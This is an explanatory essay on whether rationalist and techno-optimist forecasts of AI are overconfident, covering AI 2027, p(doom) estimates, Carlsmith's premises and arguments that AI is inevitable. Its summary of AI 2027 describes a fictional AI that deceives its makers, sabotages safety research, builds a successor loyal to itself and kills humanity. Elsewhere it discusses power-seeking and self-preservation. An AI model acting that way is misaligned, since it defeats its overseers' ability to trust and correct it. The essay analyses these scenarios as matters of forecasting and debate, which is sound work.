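# Are rationalists and techno-optimists too sure about the future of AI? The criticism, the replies and the evidence

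## The communities, their forecasts and what it means to be too confident

The rationalist community is a network of people around the forum LessWrong and a handful of blogs who try to reason well about uncertain questions, often by giving explicit probabilities for the answers. Some of its founders have written about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) for more than two decades. Techno-optimists believe that faster technological progress, including in AI, is overwhelmingly good and that nobody should hold it back. The two groups disagree about whether powerful AI will be good, but many people in both expect it soon. Critics say both groups treat speculation about AI as almost settled fact. Defenders reply that a stated probability or a detailed story is more honest than vague talk because other people can check it.

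### Where the communities came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, comes closest to being the rationalists' founder. In 2000 he co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and in 2009 he launched the blog LessWrong. His long series of essays there, the Sequences, taught readers to hold beliefs with different degrees of confidence, to revise them as evidence comes in, and to watch for biases in human judgement. Scott Alexander's blog, first Slate Star Codex and now Astral Codex Ten, became the community's other main gathering place.

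Effective altruists, who use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good, overlap heavily with the rationalists. Part of their movement developed in Oxford, where the Centre for Effective Altruism shared an office with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. AI safety researchers, who work on keeping AI systems under control and acting as humans intend, overlap with both groups. Worry about AI has also spread well beyond these communities. In May 2023 hundreds of AI experts and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By 2024 Yudkowsky's institute had concluded that human extinction is the default result of further AI development, but many other safety researchers think the danger is serious and extinction is far from the most likely outcome.

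The techno-optimists come mostly from the world of Silicon Valley founders and investors. The best-known statement of their outlook is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of 2023. When safety researchers argue for slowing AI down, techno-optimists point to the cures and wealth that would be delayed.

Many rationalists, effective altruists and safety researchers expect AI to advance and transform the world quickly. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks this view into three claims: within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, this loop will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. Williams leans towards the sceptics, who expect each step to be slower and more uneven. But he thinks that none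 of their arguments is decisive, and that the strongest ones don't count against the general direction of the forecast.

### The AI 2027 scenario

The best-known forecast from these communities, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a month-by-month story of how AI might go from clumsy assistants in mid-2025 to machines that outperform people at everything by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published it on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had left OpenAI the year before. His co-authors included Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster at the top of a RAND leaderboard; Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI policy group in Washington; and Romeo Dean, a student at Harvard. Alexander volunteered to rewrite their drafts to make them more enjoyable to read.

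In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI that is good at AI research and uses it to build the next version. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 makes the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would be without AI. Agent-2 makes it three times as fast in January 2027, and Chinese spies steal the model in February. Agent-3 follows in March and can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can do, faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, but algorithmic progress is still only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because extra coders bring diminishing returns and other bottlenecks remain. The multiplier reaches 10 in June. By September, Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research and makes a year of algorithmic progress every week. *AI 2027* dates superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every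 cognitive task, to December 2027.

Agent-4's goals differ from those of its makers. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks, but its makers could check its honesty only in narrow areas, so it comes to treat honesty as a nuisance. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their safety work, and somebody leaks their memo about it to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government officials must decide whether to continue while a Chinese rival is two months behind.

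The story splits here into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4, the successor wins the government's trust, and in mid-2030 an AI descended from it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to stop, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, brings in outside researchers and switches to systems that reason in readable English. Humans stay in control, but power rests with a small committee of executives and officials. Even in this ending, the American president at first prefers racing China to compromising, under the slogan "We win, they lose", which Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute to Andreessen in a footnote.

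In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland said the team wrote two endings because they wanted to see what success would look like and feared that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were.

AI 2027 has five research supplements, which cover the date of the first superhuman coder, the speed of progress after that, the supply of computing power, the security of AI companies and the goals that AI systems might acquire. The authors also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. The dates in the story mostly did not come from the supplements. Lifland told AXRP that the timing forecasts came late in the project, when moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting, and that they served mainly to explain the team's reasoning. The authors also acknowledged that their forecast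 was less certain after 2026. Up to the end of that year they were largely extending existing trends, but they thought the leap during 2027 from a competent AI engineer to a system better than all humans at all tasks could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster than in the story.

Within weeks of publication, almost a million people had visited the AI 2027 website and 166,000 had watched an interview with two of its authors, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance had read the story.

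### Credence, calibration, mode and median

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. People in these communities call their credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe their "p(doom)". Bets are one way to reveal credences. After the scenario appeared, a sceptic named Jan Kulveit bet the AI Futures Project that the scenario would prove less accurate than a similar piece Kokotajlo had written in 2021. Kulveit stands to win $100 or lose $800. He could expect to profit only if his credence in winning was above 8/9, or about 89%, so in this case the sceptic held the strong opinion.

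Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days they give a 70% chance of rain. Judging calibration takes a long run of forecasts, so one dry day doesn't show whether the forecaster is well calibrated, and a single outcome can't show that someone who gave an event a 30% chance was badly calibrated.

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level, often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A good timeline spreads probability over many dates. Suppose that in 2025 a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later years and "never". The mode, or most likely year, is 2027. The median, the date by which the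 chance of arrival reaches 50%, falls in 2029, because the probabilities through the end of 2028 add up to only 45%. Although 2027 is the most likely year, the forecaster sees an 80% chance that AGI will arrive in another year or never.

The position was similar for *AI 2027*. Its team considered 2027 the single most likely year, but the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives later medians for AGI, 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog, Alexander suggested that readers take the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", one in which things move faster than in about four out of five of the futures he could imagine.

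The mode and median of a forecast differ partly because of shocks. The AI Futures Project gave the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest, each of which has a 30% chance of happening and would delay AI. A scenario that assumes the more likely outcome at every step leaves out all three. But if the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so at least one is more likely to happen than not.

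### Four ways to be too confident

Critics who call these communities too sure of themselves may mean any of four faults, and a person can commit one without the others.

The simplest criticism is that the probabilities are too extreme. On this view, someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 95% should move closer to the middle. The same criticism applies to a sceptic who puts it at 1%, since that is just as strong a claim and needs just as much evidence.

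Odds can also lack a basis, whether they are extreme or moderate. On a roulette wheel with 37 pockets, the chance that the ball misses number 17 is 36/37, or about 97%. That figure is extreme, but it has an excellent basis. Someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 50% because no better number comes to mind has hardly any basis for the estimate, even though it is moderate. Lowering an estimate from 95% to 50% therefore won't satisfy a critic who thinks that nobody can put a meaningful number on the question.

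Presentation can also make a forecast look much surer than its authors are, even when their views are cautious and well founded. *AI 2027* invites this because its authors chose a title with a year in it, and newspaper headlines added to the impression. The *New York Times* ran Douthat's (2025) conversation with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". In January 2026, after the team had published later dates, the Irish Examiner ran an article headlined *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The headline made the forecast sound like a scheduled event that Kokotajlo had postponed, although the article did mention that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess. The AI Futures Project protested that it had never been confident of 2027, but conceded that it had not reported its old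 medians "very prominently".

An outcome can be very likely without being inevitable, which would mean it will happen whatever people decide to do. Suppose someone gives disaster a 95% chance if AI development carries on unchecked and a 10% chance if governments agree to a pause, and thinks a pause is as likely as not. Their overall probability of disaster is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 52.5%. They are nearly sure of disaster without a pause, so they have good reason to campaign for one. They would think the campaign pointless if they believed disaster was inevitable.

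Some forecasters make their predictions conditional on what people choose to do. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and in the same post they urge the industry to pause. The title of the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also conditional.

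The AI Futures Project, by contrast, holds that superintelligence "will eventually be built" but does not name the year with any confidence. When the group proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040, Axios summarized its position as the view that people can slow the technology down but can't prevent it. That comes close to calling superintelligence inevitable, but it leaves open when it will arrive and whether it will end badly. In the scenario, the tech industry and the intelligence agencies insist that AGI is inevitable and use this to argue for getting there first.

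### Why the dispute sharpened in autumn 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that AI development at Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping with the work. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Within days the AI Futures Project had moved its forecasts earlier, and Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI, seemed to be on its way in 2027 after all. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months. But Mother Jones, which collected these statements, also cited a study in which OpenAI found only a small increase in its own models' rate of progress, and added that most of the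 AI safety community still expected such extreme dangers to be years away. Rationalists also disagreed among themselves. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the move to shorter timelines, but put the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half and worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in that year as the baseline.

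## The view that probabilities of AI catastrophe are guesses presented as measurements

Estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity, or permanently take power away from it, cover almost the whole range from 0% to 100%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected several: 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, gave 10% to 20% and told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers, asked about the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, also gave answers from 0% to 100%.

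The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree with Hinton that these probabilities are guesses, and think they should therefore be kept out of public policy. They argued this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) and republished it in October 2026, when they thought talk of p(doom) was driving public debate more than ever. They argue that the odds lack a basis. Because probabilities usually come from a tested method, a number carries an authority that the same opinion in words would not. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, everybody would ask for their evidence. They want policymakers to ask for evidence behind p(doom) too.

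### Past cases, theory and judgement

A forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic that a probability is sound can count past cases, reason from a trusted theory, or ask the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three methods fail for human extinction from AI.

Car insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from how often similar drivers have had one. Those similar drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is. No class is the single correct one. An insurer could use drivers in the same city or drivers of the same age, and the estimate might shift by 20% or so, which insurers can tolerate. Choosing a class is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the eurozone had no precedent but could still count as a failed negotiation,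 a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion.

To estimate the chance of extinction from AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, notes that the most literal class, deaths that AI has already caused, would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but only for current systems, when people are worried about future ones.

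Theory can supply a probability when there are no past cases, as it does for large asteroid impacts. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can model how the frequency of impacts depends on their energy. They can extend that relationship to get the frequency of large impacts, then use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture around the world. The method works because an asteroid strike is a purely physical event.

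Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some forecasters have estimated the computing power that AGI would need by assuming that it must perform about as many computations as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this much shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation, and it doesn't address whether people could control AGI. A reader who commented on their essay added that asteroid risk has a natural baseline, the chance of disaster if people do nothing. AI exists only because people build it, and companies try to make it controllable anyway because customers want products that follow instructions. It is therefore hard to say what "doing nothing" about AI risk would mean, and readers can't tell from a p(doom) alone which human responses its author has assumed.

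The remaining basis for a probability is the forecaster's judgement. Some people forecast geopolitics better than others, and a sceptic may sensibly defer to them without hearing their reasons. But a fine record on elections would be no reason to believe someone who predicted that aliens would land within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction caused by AI is just as far from anything on which forecasters have proved themselves. They consider a months-long tournament in 2022 the best forecasting exercise on the question so far. In it, high estimates from AI experts were at least 100 times as large as low estimates from superforecasters, people with a proven record in scored tournaments. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the reasons both groups wrote down were the same speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligence.

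They also argue that a track record can't show who is good at judging rare events. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and one always reports it, while the other does the same but never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their forecasts differ on only 1% of questions, and by at most one percentage point. The logarithmic score grades forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. On that score, the gap between their averages is of the order of 0.01², or one in 10,000. The effect of luck on the averages shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so it takes roughly 1/0.01⁴, or 100 million, questions to tell the two apart. With the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome, it takes about a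 trillion.

The calculation holds for scores averaged over every kind of question, but an examiner could look at the rare events alone. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance to each of 1,000 unrelated events should see about ten of them happen. If the true chance of each is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen, a result a well-calibrated forecaster would get only about once in 23,000 tries. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong to say that gross exaggeration of small risks can't be detected even in principle. Their stronger objection is that someone who exaggerates the risk of earthquakes and bank failures may or may not exaggerate the risk from AI.

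They suspect that the guesses tend to be too high. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. In the AI safety community, they write, a high p(doom) seems to have become a way to signal commitment. Averaging many guesses won't remove a bias that most of the guessers share. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, the 2026 study that reported the researchers' answers, also gives answers to the same question from 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median estimate was 10%, the middle 90% of estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, and more reasoning barely changed them. The models agreed far more closely than the human experts did. But the models probably learned from much of the same text, and if so, their agreement is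 poor evidence about the risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor support some kinds of forecasting, including forecasts of milestones such as AI's effects on the economy, and Narayanan advises a panel that forecasts AI progress. They agreed with a 96% forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, that AI would match humans on certain graduate exams before 2040, although they thought exam results revealed little about the wider world. They accept that one-off events can have probabilities, and they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone.

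### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had already made the best attempt at a method for estimating the risk. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he asked how likely it was that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He meant systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people. He broke the route to catastrophe into six premises and gave each a subjective probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

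| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's credence | Ten points higher | Ten points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 75% | 55% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 50% | 30% |
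| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 75% | 55% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good the future can be | 95% | 100% | 85% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **12.7%** | **1.6%** |

Carlsmith multiplied the six credences, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, and got about 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that didn't fit the premises.

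Small changes to the credences in the table also change the result a lot. It would be hard to defend 40% for the third premise against someone who preferred 30% or 50%. Raising every credence by ten points, with the last one capped at 100%, gives a product of 12.7%, while lowering every credence by ten points gives 1.6%. Carlsmith's own low and high figures produced an even wider range, from about 1% to about 40%. He also reported that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall figure to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total, but raising each premise by less than ten points would have been enough to produce it.

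Other people who worked through the premises reached estimates that were much further apart. Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, gave 65%. The philosopher David Thorstad gave 0.00002%, a figure more than three million times smaller. Most of the gap came from the third and fifth premises. Carlsmith's method still relies on judgement, but it divides the problem into six smaller questions, so two people can at least see where they disagree. Carlsmith claimed little more for it. He gave numbers because he thought a phrase like "significant risk" would make his view harder to understand and dispute. He also shared the worry about selection, since he discussed these questions mostly with friends and colleagues who were unusually concerned about AI.

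### The multiple-stage problem

Dividing a forecast into steps can itself lower the final probability. If a forecaster gives each step 80%, the combined probability is 26% for six steps, 11% for ten and about 1% for twenty. People are reluctant to give any step 99%, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing more steps. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

Carlsmith warned readers about this problem and two related ones. People find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds if the early steps came true, so they may set the later credences too low. The catastrophe could also happen in a way that the list leaves out, which makes the product a lower bound. As a check, Carlsmith rebuilt the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak test because he was already used to thinking in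 terms of the original six.

Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, assigned 85%, 95% and 95% to three premises of his own, which gave about 77%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he called even that a bit too low, partly because of the multiple-stage problem. But he thought a gap as large as the one between 5% and 77% had to come from disagreement about the world rather than from arithmetic.

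The blogger Jeff Kaufman defended estimating probabilities in stages in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), after Yudkowsky had cited one of his estimates as an egregious example of the fallacy. Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. He had made each figure conditional on the earlier steps and had looked for other routes to success. He also wanted the answer to be high, so he had no motive to add obstacles. He argued that listing the steps makes a forecaster think about everything that has to go right. He pointed out that people commonly use this method to estimate what share of potential customers will buy something, and that it works fairly well. However, businesses can check those estimates against real customers, and there is no similar way to check estimates of AI extinction.

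It is just as easy to produce a high estimate by listing many routes to disaster. Someone who lists ten independent routes and gives each a 10% chance arrives at 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The number of steps or routes on a list reflects how its author chose to set out the problem much more than it reflects the risk.

### The Challenger launch

The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price thinks critics are asking for a kind of probability that people who manage risks seldom have. His example in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had affected the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had foreseen such a catastrophe six months earlier, and the day before the launch they argued for hours against flying.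 NASA officials were scornful, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers.

NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman, who took part in the official investigation of the Challenger disaster, found that the engineers he asked put the risk at about 1 in 100. The engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on. Price argues that AI differs from this case only in degree. When people can't avoid a choice, because doing nothing is itself one of the options, they have to work with experts' rough and disputed estimates of the odds.

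Challenger shows that expert judgement can be very useful before there are enough statistics to measure a risk, but AI extinction is a harder case. Price himself points out that the engineers had designed the system whose failure they predicted, and that nobody is about to launch AGI tomorrow. The engineers also had data on how the seals behaved. The shuttle's full record later made it possible to check the estimates of its risk. NASA lost two of 135 missions, which fits odds of 1 in 100 and all but rules out 1 in 100,000. There will never be a similar record to separate good estimates of extinction risk from bad ones.

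### Probabilities for events that happen once

Some critics go further than Narayanan and Kapoor. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, records two speakers who dismissed any probability of AI doom as invalid. They held that a probability is valid only if the event has happened before and its mechanism is known.

Alexander answers that position in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). Frequentists tie probability to how often something happens in repeated trials. Alexander asks readers to consider a fair coin, a coin they suspect is biased without knowing which way, and an unknown process with two possible results, arbitrarily named heads and tails. The chance of heads is 50% in each case, though readers know much more about the fair coin than about the unknown process. Alexander thinks a probability describes the balance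 between outcomes, and people can ask separately how much evidence supports it. He concedes that people hold their probabilities about AI less firmly than those about elections or Mars landings, but he still thinks a number is the best way to express a tentative opinion.

Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander, so his essay does little to weaken their argument. They worry that a policymaker who hears "10%" will assume somebody measured it, and Alexander's coin example shows how easily that could happen. One person can say 50% after seeing a million tosses and another can say it after seeing none, and a listener can't tell from the number which is which.

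Alexander also writes that someone with zero knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should put the chance at 50%. This is doubtful, because the answer depends on how that person divides up the possibilities. Dividing them into destruction and survival gives each a 50% chance, but dividing them into extinction, survival under the rule of machines and survival in freedom gives each a third. Someone with no knowledge has no reason to prefer either list. Alexander adds, more convincingly, that nobody is totally ignorant. Everyone knows that most technologies haven't destroyed the world, and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. That knowledge makes some estimates implausible but is compatible with many others.

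### The chance that the argument is wrong

A probability that comes out of an argument holds only if the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows, using the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth as their test case. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

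Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. That number is only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose also that there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, so the overall chance of catastrophe is about 1,000 times the report's figure. A flaw rate of one in 1,000 is generous to the report. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

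The formula also lowers very high estimates. If the argument for Yampolskiy's 99.99% has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 20% if it were, the estimate falls to 0.9 × 0.9999 + 0.1 × 0.20, or about 92%. A sceptic whose argument gives one in a million, with the same 10% chance of error and a 1% risk if the argument fails, should say about 0.1%, which is a thousand times higher. Anyone who says the risk is negligible therefore needs to be extraordinarily sure of their reasoning.

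Ord and colleagues note that the correction hardly matters for middling estimates, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%. This assumes the argument is very unlikely to be wrong, and few people would be that confident in six premises about the world in 2070. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that Carlsmith's argument is sound. Carlsmith's 5% estimate then becomes 3% if the reader would otherwise put the risk at 1%, or 12.5% if they would otherwise put it at 20%. The reader has to get this other estimate from outside the argument, because no argument can fully account for the chance that it is itself flawed. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that anyone who takes this seriously will inevitably end up with a guess. Ord and colleagues are more hopeful, because a second, independent argument makes it less likely that every argument for a conclusion is flawed.

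### Why the experts disagree

If the probabilities come from judgement, it matters what shapes that judgement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts whose beliefs fell into two clusters. One group regards AI as a tool that humans can control. They tend to think that future AI won't have goals of its own, that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The other group regards advanced AI as an agent that may escape control, and expects it to develop a drive to preserve itself. The two groups disagree about much the same questions that Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth premises address.

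The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with safety research. About 63% of all respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Field suggests that safety researchers should start by explaining their basic concepts better. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to learn the vocabulary, and a survey taken at one moment can't show whether the worry or the familiarity came first.

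The sample was also small. Only 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the roughly ten safety researchers came through a single fellowship. Respondents rated how far they agreed with various statements about risk, so their answers can't show why one expert says 5% and another 50%. The answers do show that experts can disagree about the danger and still take it seriously. While 43% thought people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them.

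### How much of the argument survives

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has a tested way to calculate p(doom). Researchers who take the danger seriously admit this, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a long survey of the risks, states that no standard method exists. A policymaker who treats an estimate of 10% as if an insurer had calculated it has misunderstood it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that the estimates are too high is less well supported. They describe plausible biases without measuring any of them. They set aside the reasons forecasters might guess too low, because they find those less persuasive and think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict AI. Their view on the burden of proof is political and can't show whether the estimates are too high or too low. A lack of evidence also undermines low estimates as much as high ones. When Lina Khan, then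 chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies a threshold near 0.015%. They also wrote that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk. That is also a forecast about existential risk, and it has no better reference class than the forecasts they reject.

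Some of the premises are easier to check than others. Long before any catastrophe, people will be able to see whether companies can build capable AI systems that plan, and whether they have strong reasons to. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think that success at forecasting milestones is evidence of skill. Failures in weaker systems may provide evidence on the third and fourth premises. Nobody can safely test the fifth premise, that the damage would grow until humanity had permanently lost power. Kokotajlo gave it a probability of 95%, and Thorstad gave it 0.5%.

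## The view that these communities present their future as inevitable

Some critics care less about the odds of catastrophe than about whether people have a choice. They accuse the people who build, fund and worry about AI of describing its future as inevitable, as if the public could only adapt to it. Four well-known texts published between 2023 and 2025 are the obvious places to look for this claim, but only one makes it outright.

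### Mechanize and the technology tree

Mechanize is a start-up that wants to automate every job in the economy. Its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, think this will happen with or without them. In *The future of AI is already written* (October 2025), they argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have largely fixed which technologies humanity will develop, and in what order. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which still reaches the valley floor if people put barriers in its way.

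Barnett and colleagues point out that several people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Societies that had no contact with each other have also arrived at similar solutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigated fields, cities laid out on grids and tax collectors.

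Barnett and colleagues try to explain why people have rejected some technologies and not others. Americans could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil and gas did the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, so countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict strong encryption, but its efforts collapsed within five years. People do seem to have rejected human cloning, but Barnett and colleagues argue that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage, so one generation of restraint proves little. They argue that AI could in principle do any task, and that a country that rejected it would soon fall behind.

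They use the same reasoning against the hope that AI will only ever assist human workers. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, but a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once.

The example of Hall and Héroult shows that the invention didn't depend on either man. It doesn't show that societies are unable to refuse an invention, because people on both sides of the Atlantic wanted cheap aluminium. A list of successful inventions also leaves out any that people stopped early. Nuclear weapons support the argument only in part. Nobody prevented their invention, but just nine countries have them, far fewer than could build them.

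The claim is also hard to test, because Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay a technology but don't limit how long that delay could last. A 50-year delay would determine whether most people now alive ever see full automation, and give researchers 50 more years to learn how to control AI.

Luke Drago, co-founder of the company Workshop Labs, argues in *Technocalvinism* that technologies don't have to arrive in a fixed order, because people can speed up some relative to others. The order matters even if every technology arrives in the end, because a method for controlling a dangerous system is worth much more if it comes before the system than after it.

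Barnett and colleagues also argue that full automation is desirable, because it would bring medical cures and great wealth, and that people should therefore speed it up. They end by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and help "accelerate the inevitable".

### Andreessen, Aschenbrenner and Altman

Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) is written as a creed, with the words "We believe" appearing 113 times, according to Fortune's *Marc Andreessen just dropped a 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'* (2023). Some of the beliefs sound like prophecy. Andreessen calls markets and technology a machine that "spirals continuously upward", and expects humanity's descendants to live in the stars.

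But Andreessen also wants people to keep the spiral going by "conscious and deliberate" effort, which would be unnecessary if nothing could stop it. He writes that AI can save lives "if we let it". He complains that Americans never built the 1,000 nuclear power plants President Nixon called for in 1973, and says they could still build them whenever they decide to. Near the end he quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that the future is "open, not predetermined". Andreessen fears that people will choose wrongly, so the manifesto is a statement of hope and a call to action. Its overconfidence is about benefits, since he calls it a form of murder to hold back AI that would have prevented deaths but never asks how many deaths AI might cause.

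Leopold Aschenbrenner's essays are harder to classify. After OpenAI fired him in April 2024, he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He expected training compute and algorithmic efficiency each to grow roughly threefold a year, for a combined gain of about tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold over four years. He thought this would bring another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likened to a preschooler becoming a bright high-school student. He expected AI systems to then take over AI research and fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

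Aschenbrenner is forecasting from trends, but he often writes as if the outcome were settled, as when he says that by the end of the decade "we will have superintelligence". His caveats come mainly in the closing chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, where he says he expects to have got important parts of the story wrong. He also calls it the "single most likely scenario" among a wide range there, so, as with *AI 2027*, it may still be unlikely to come true.

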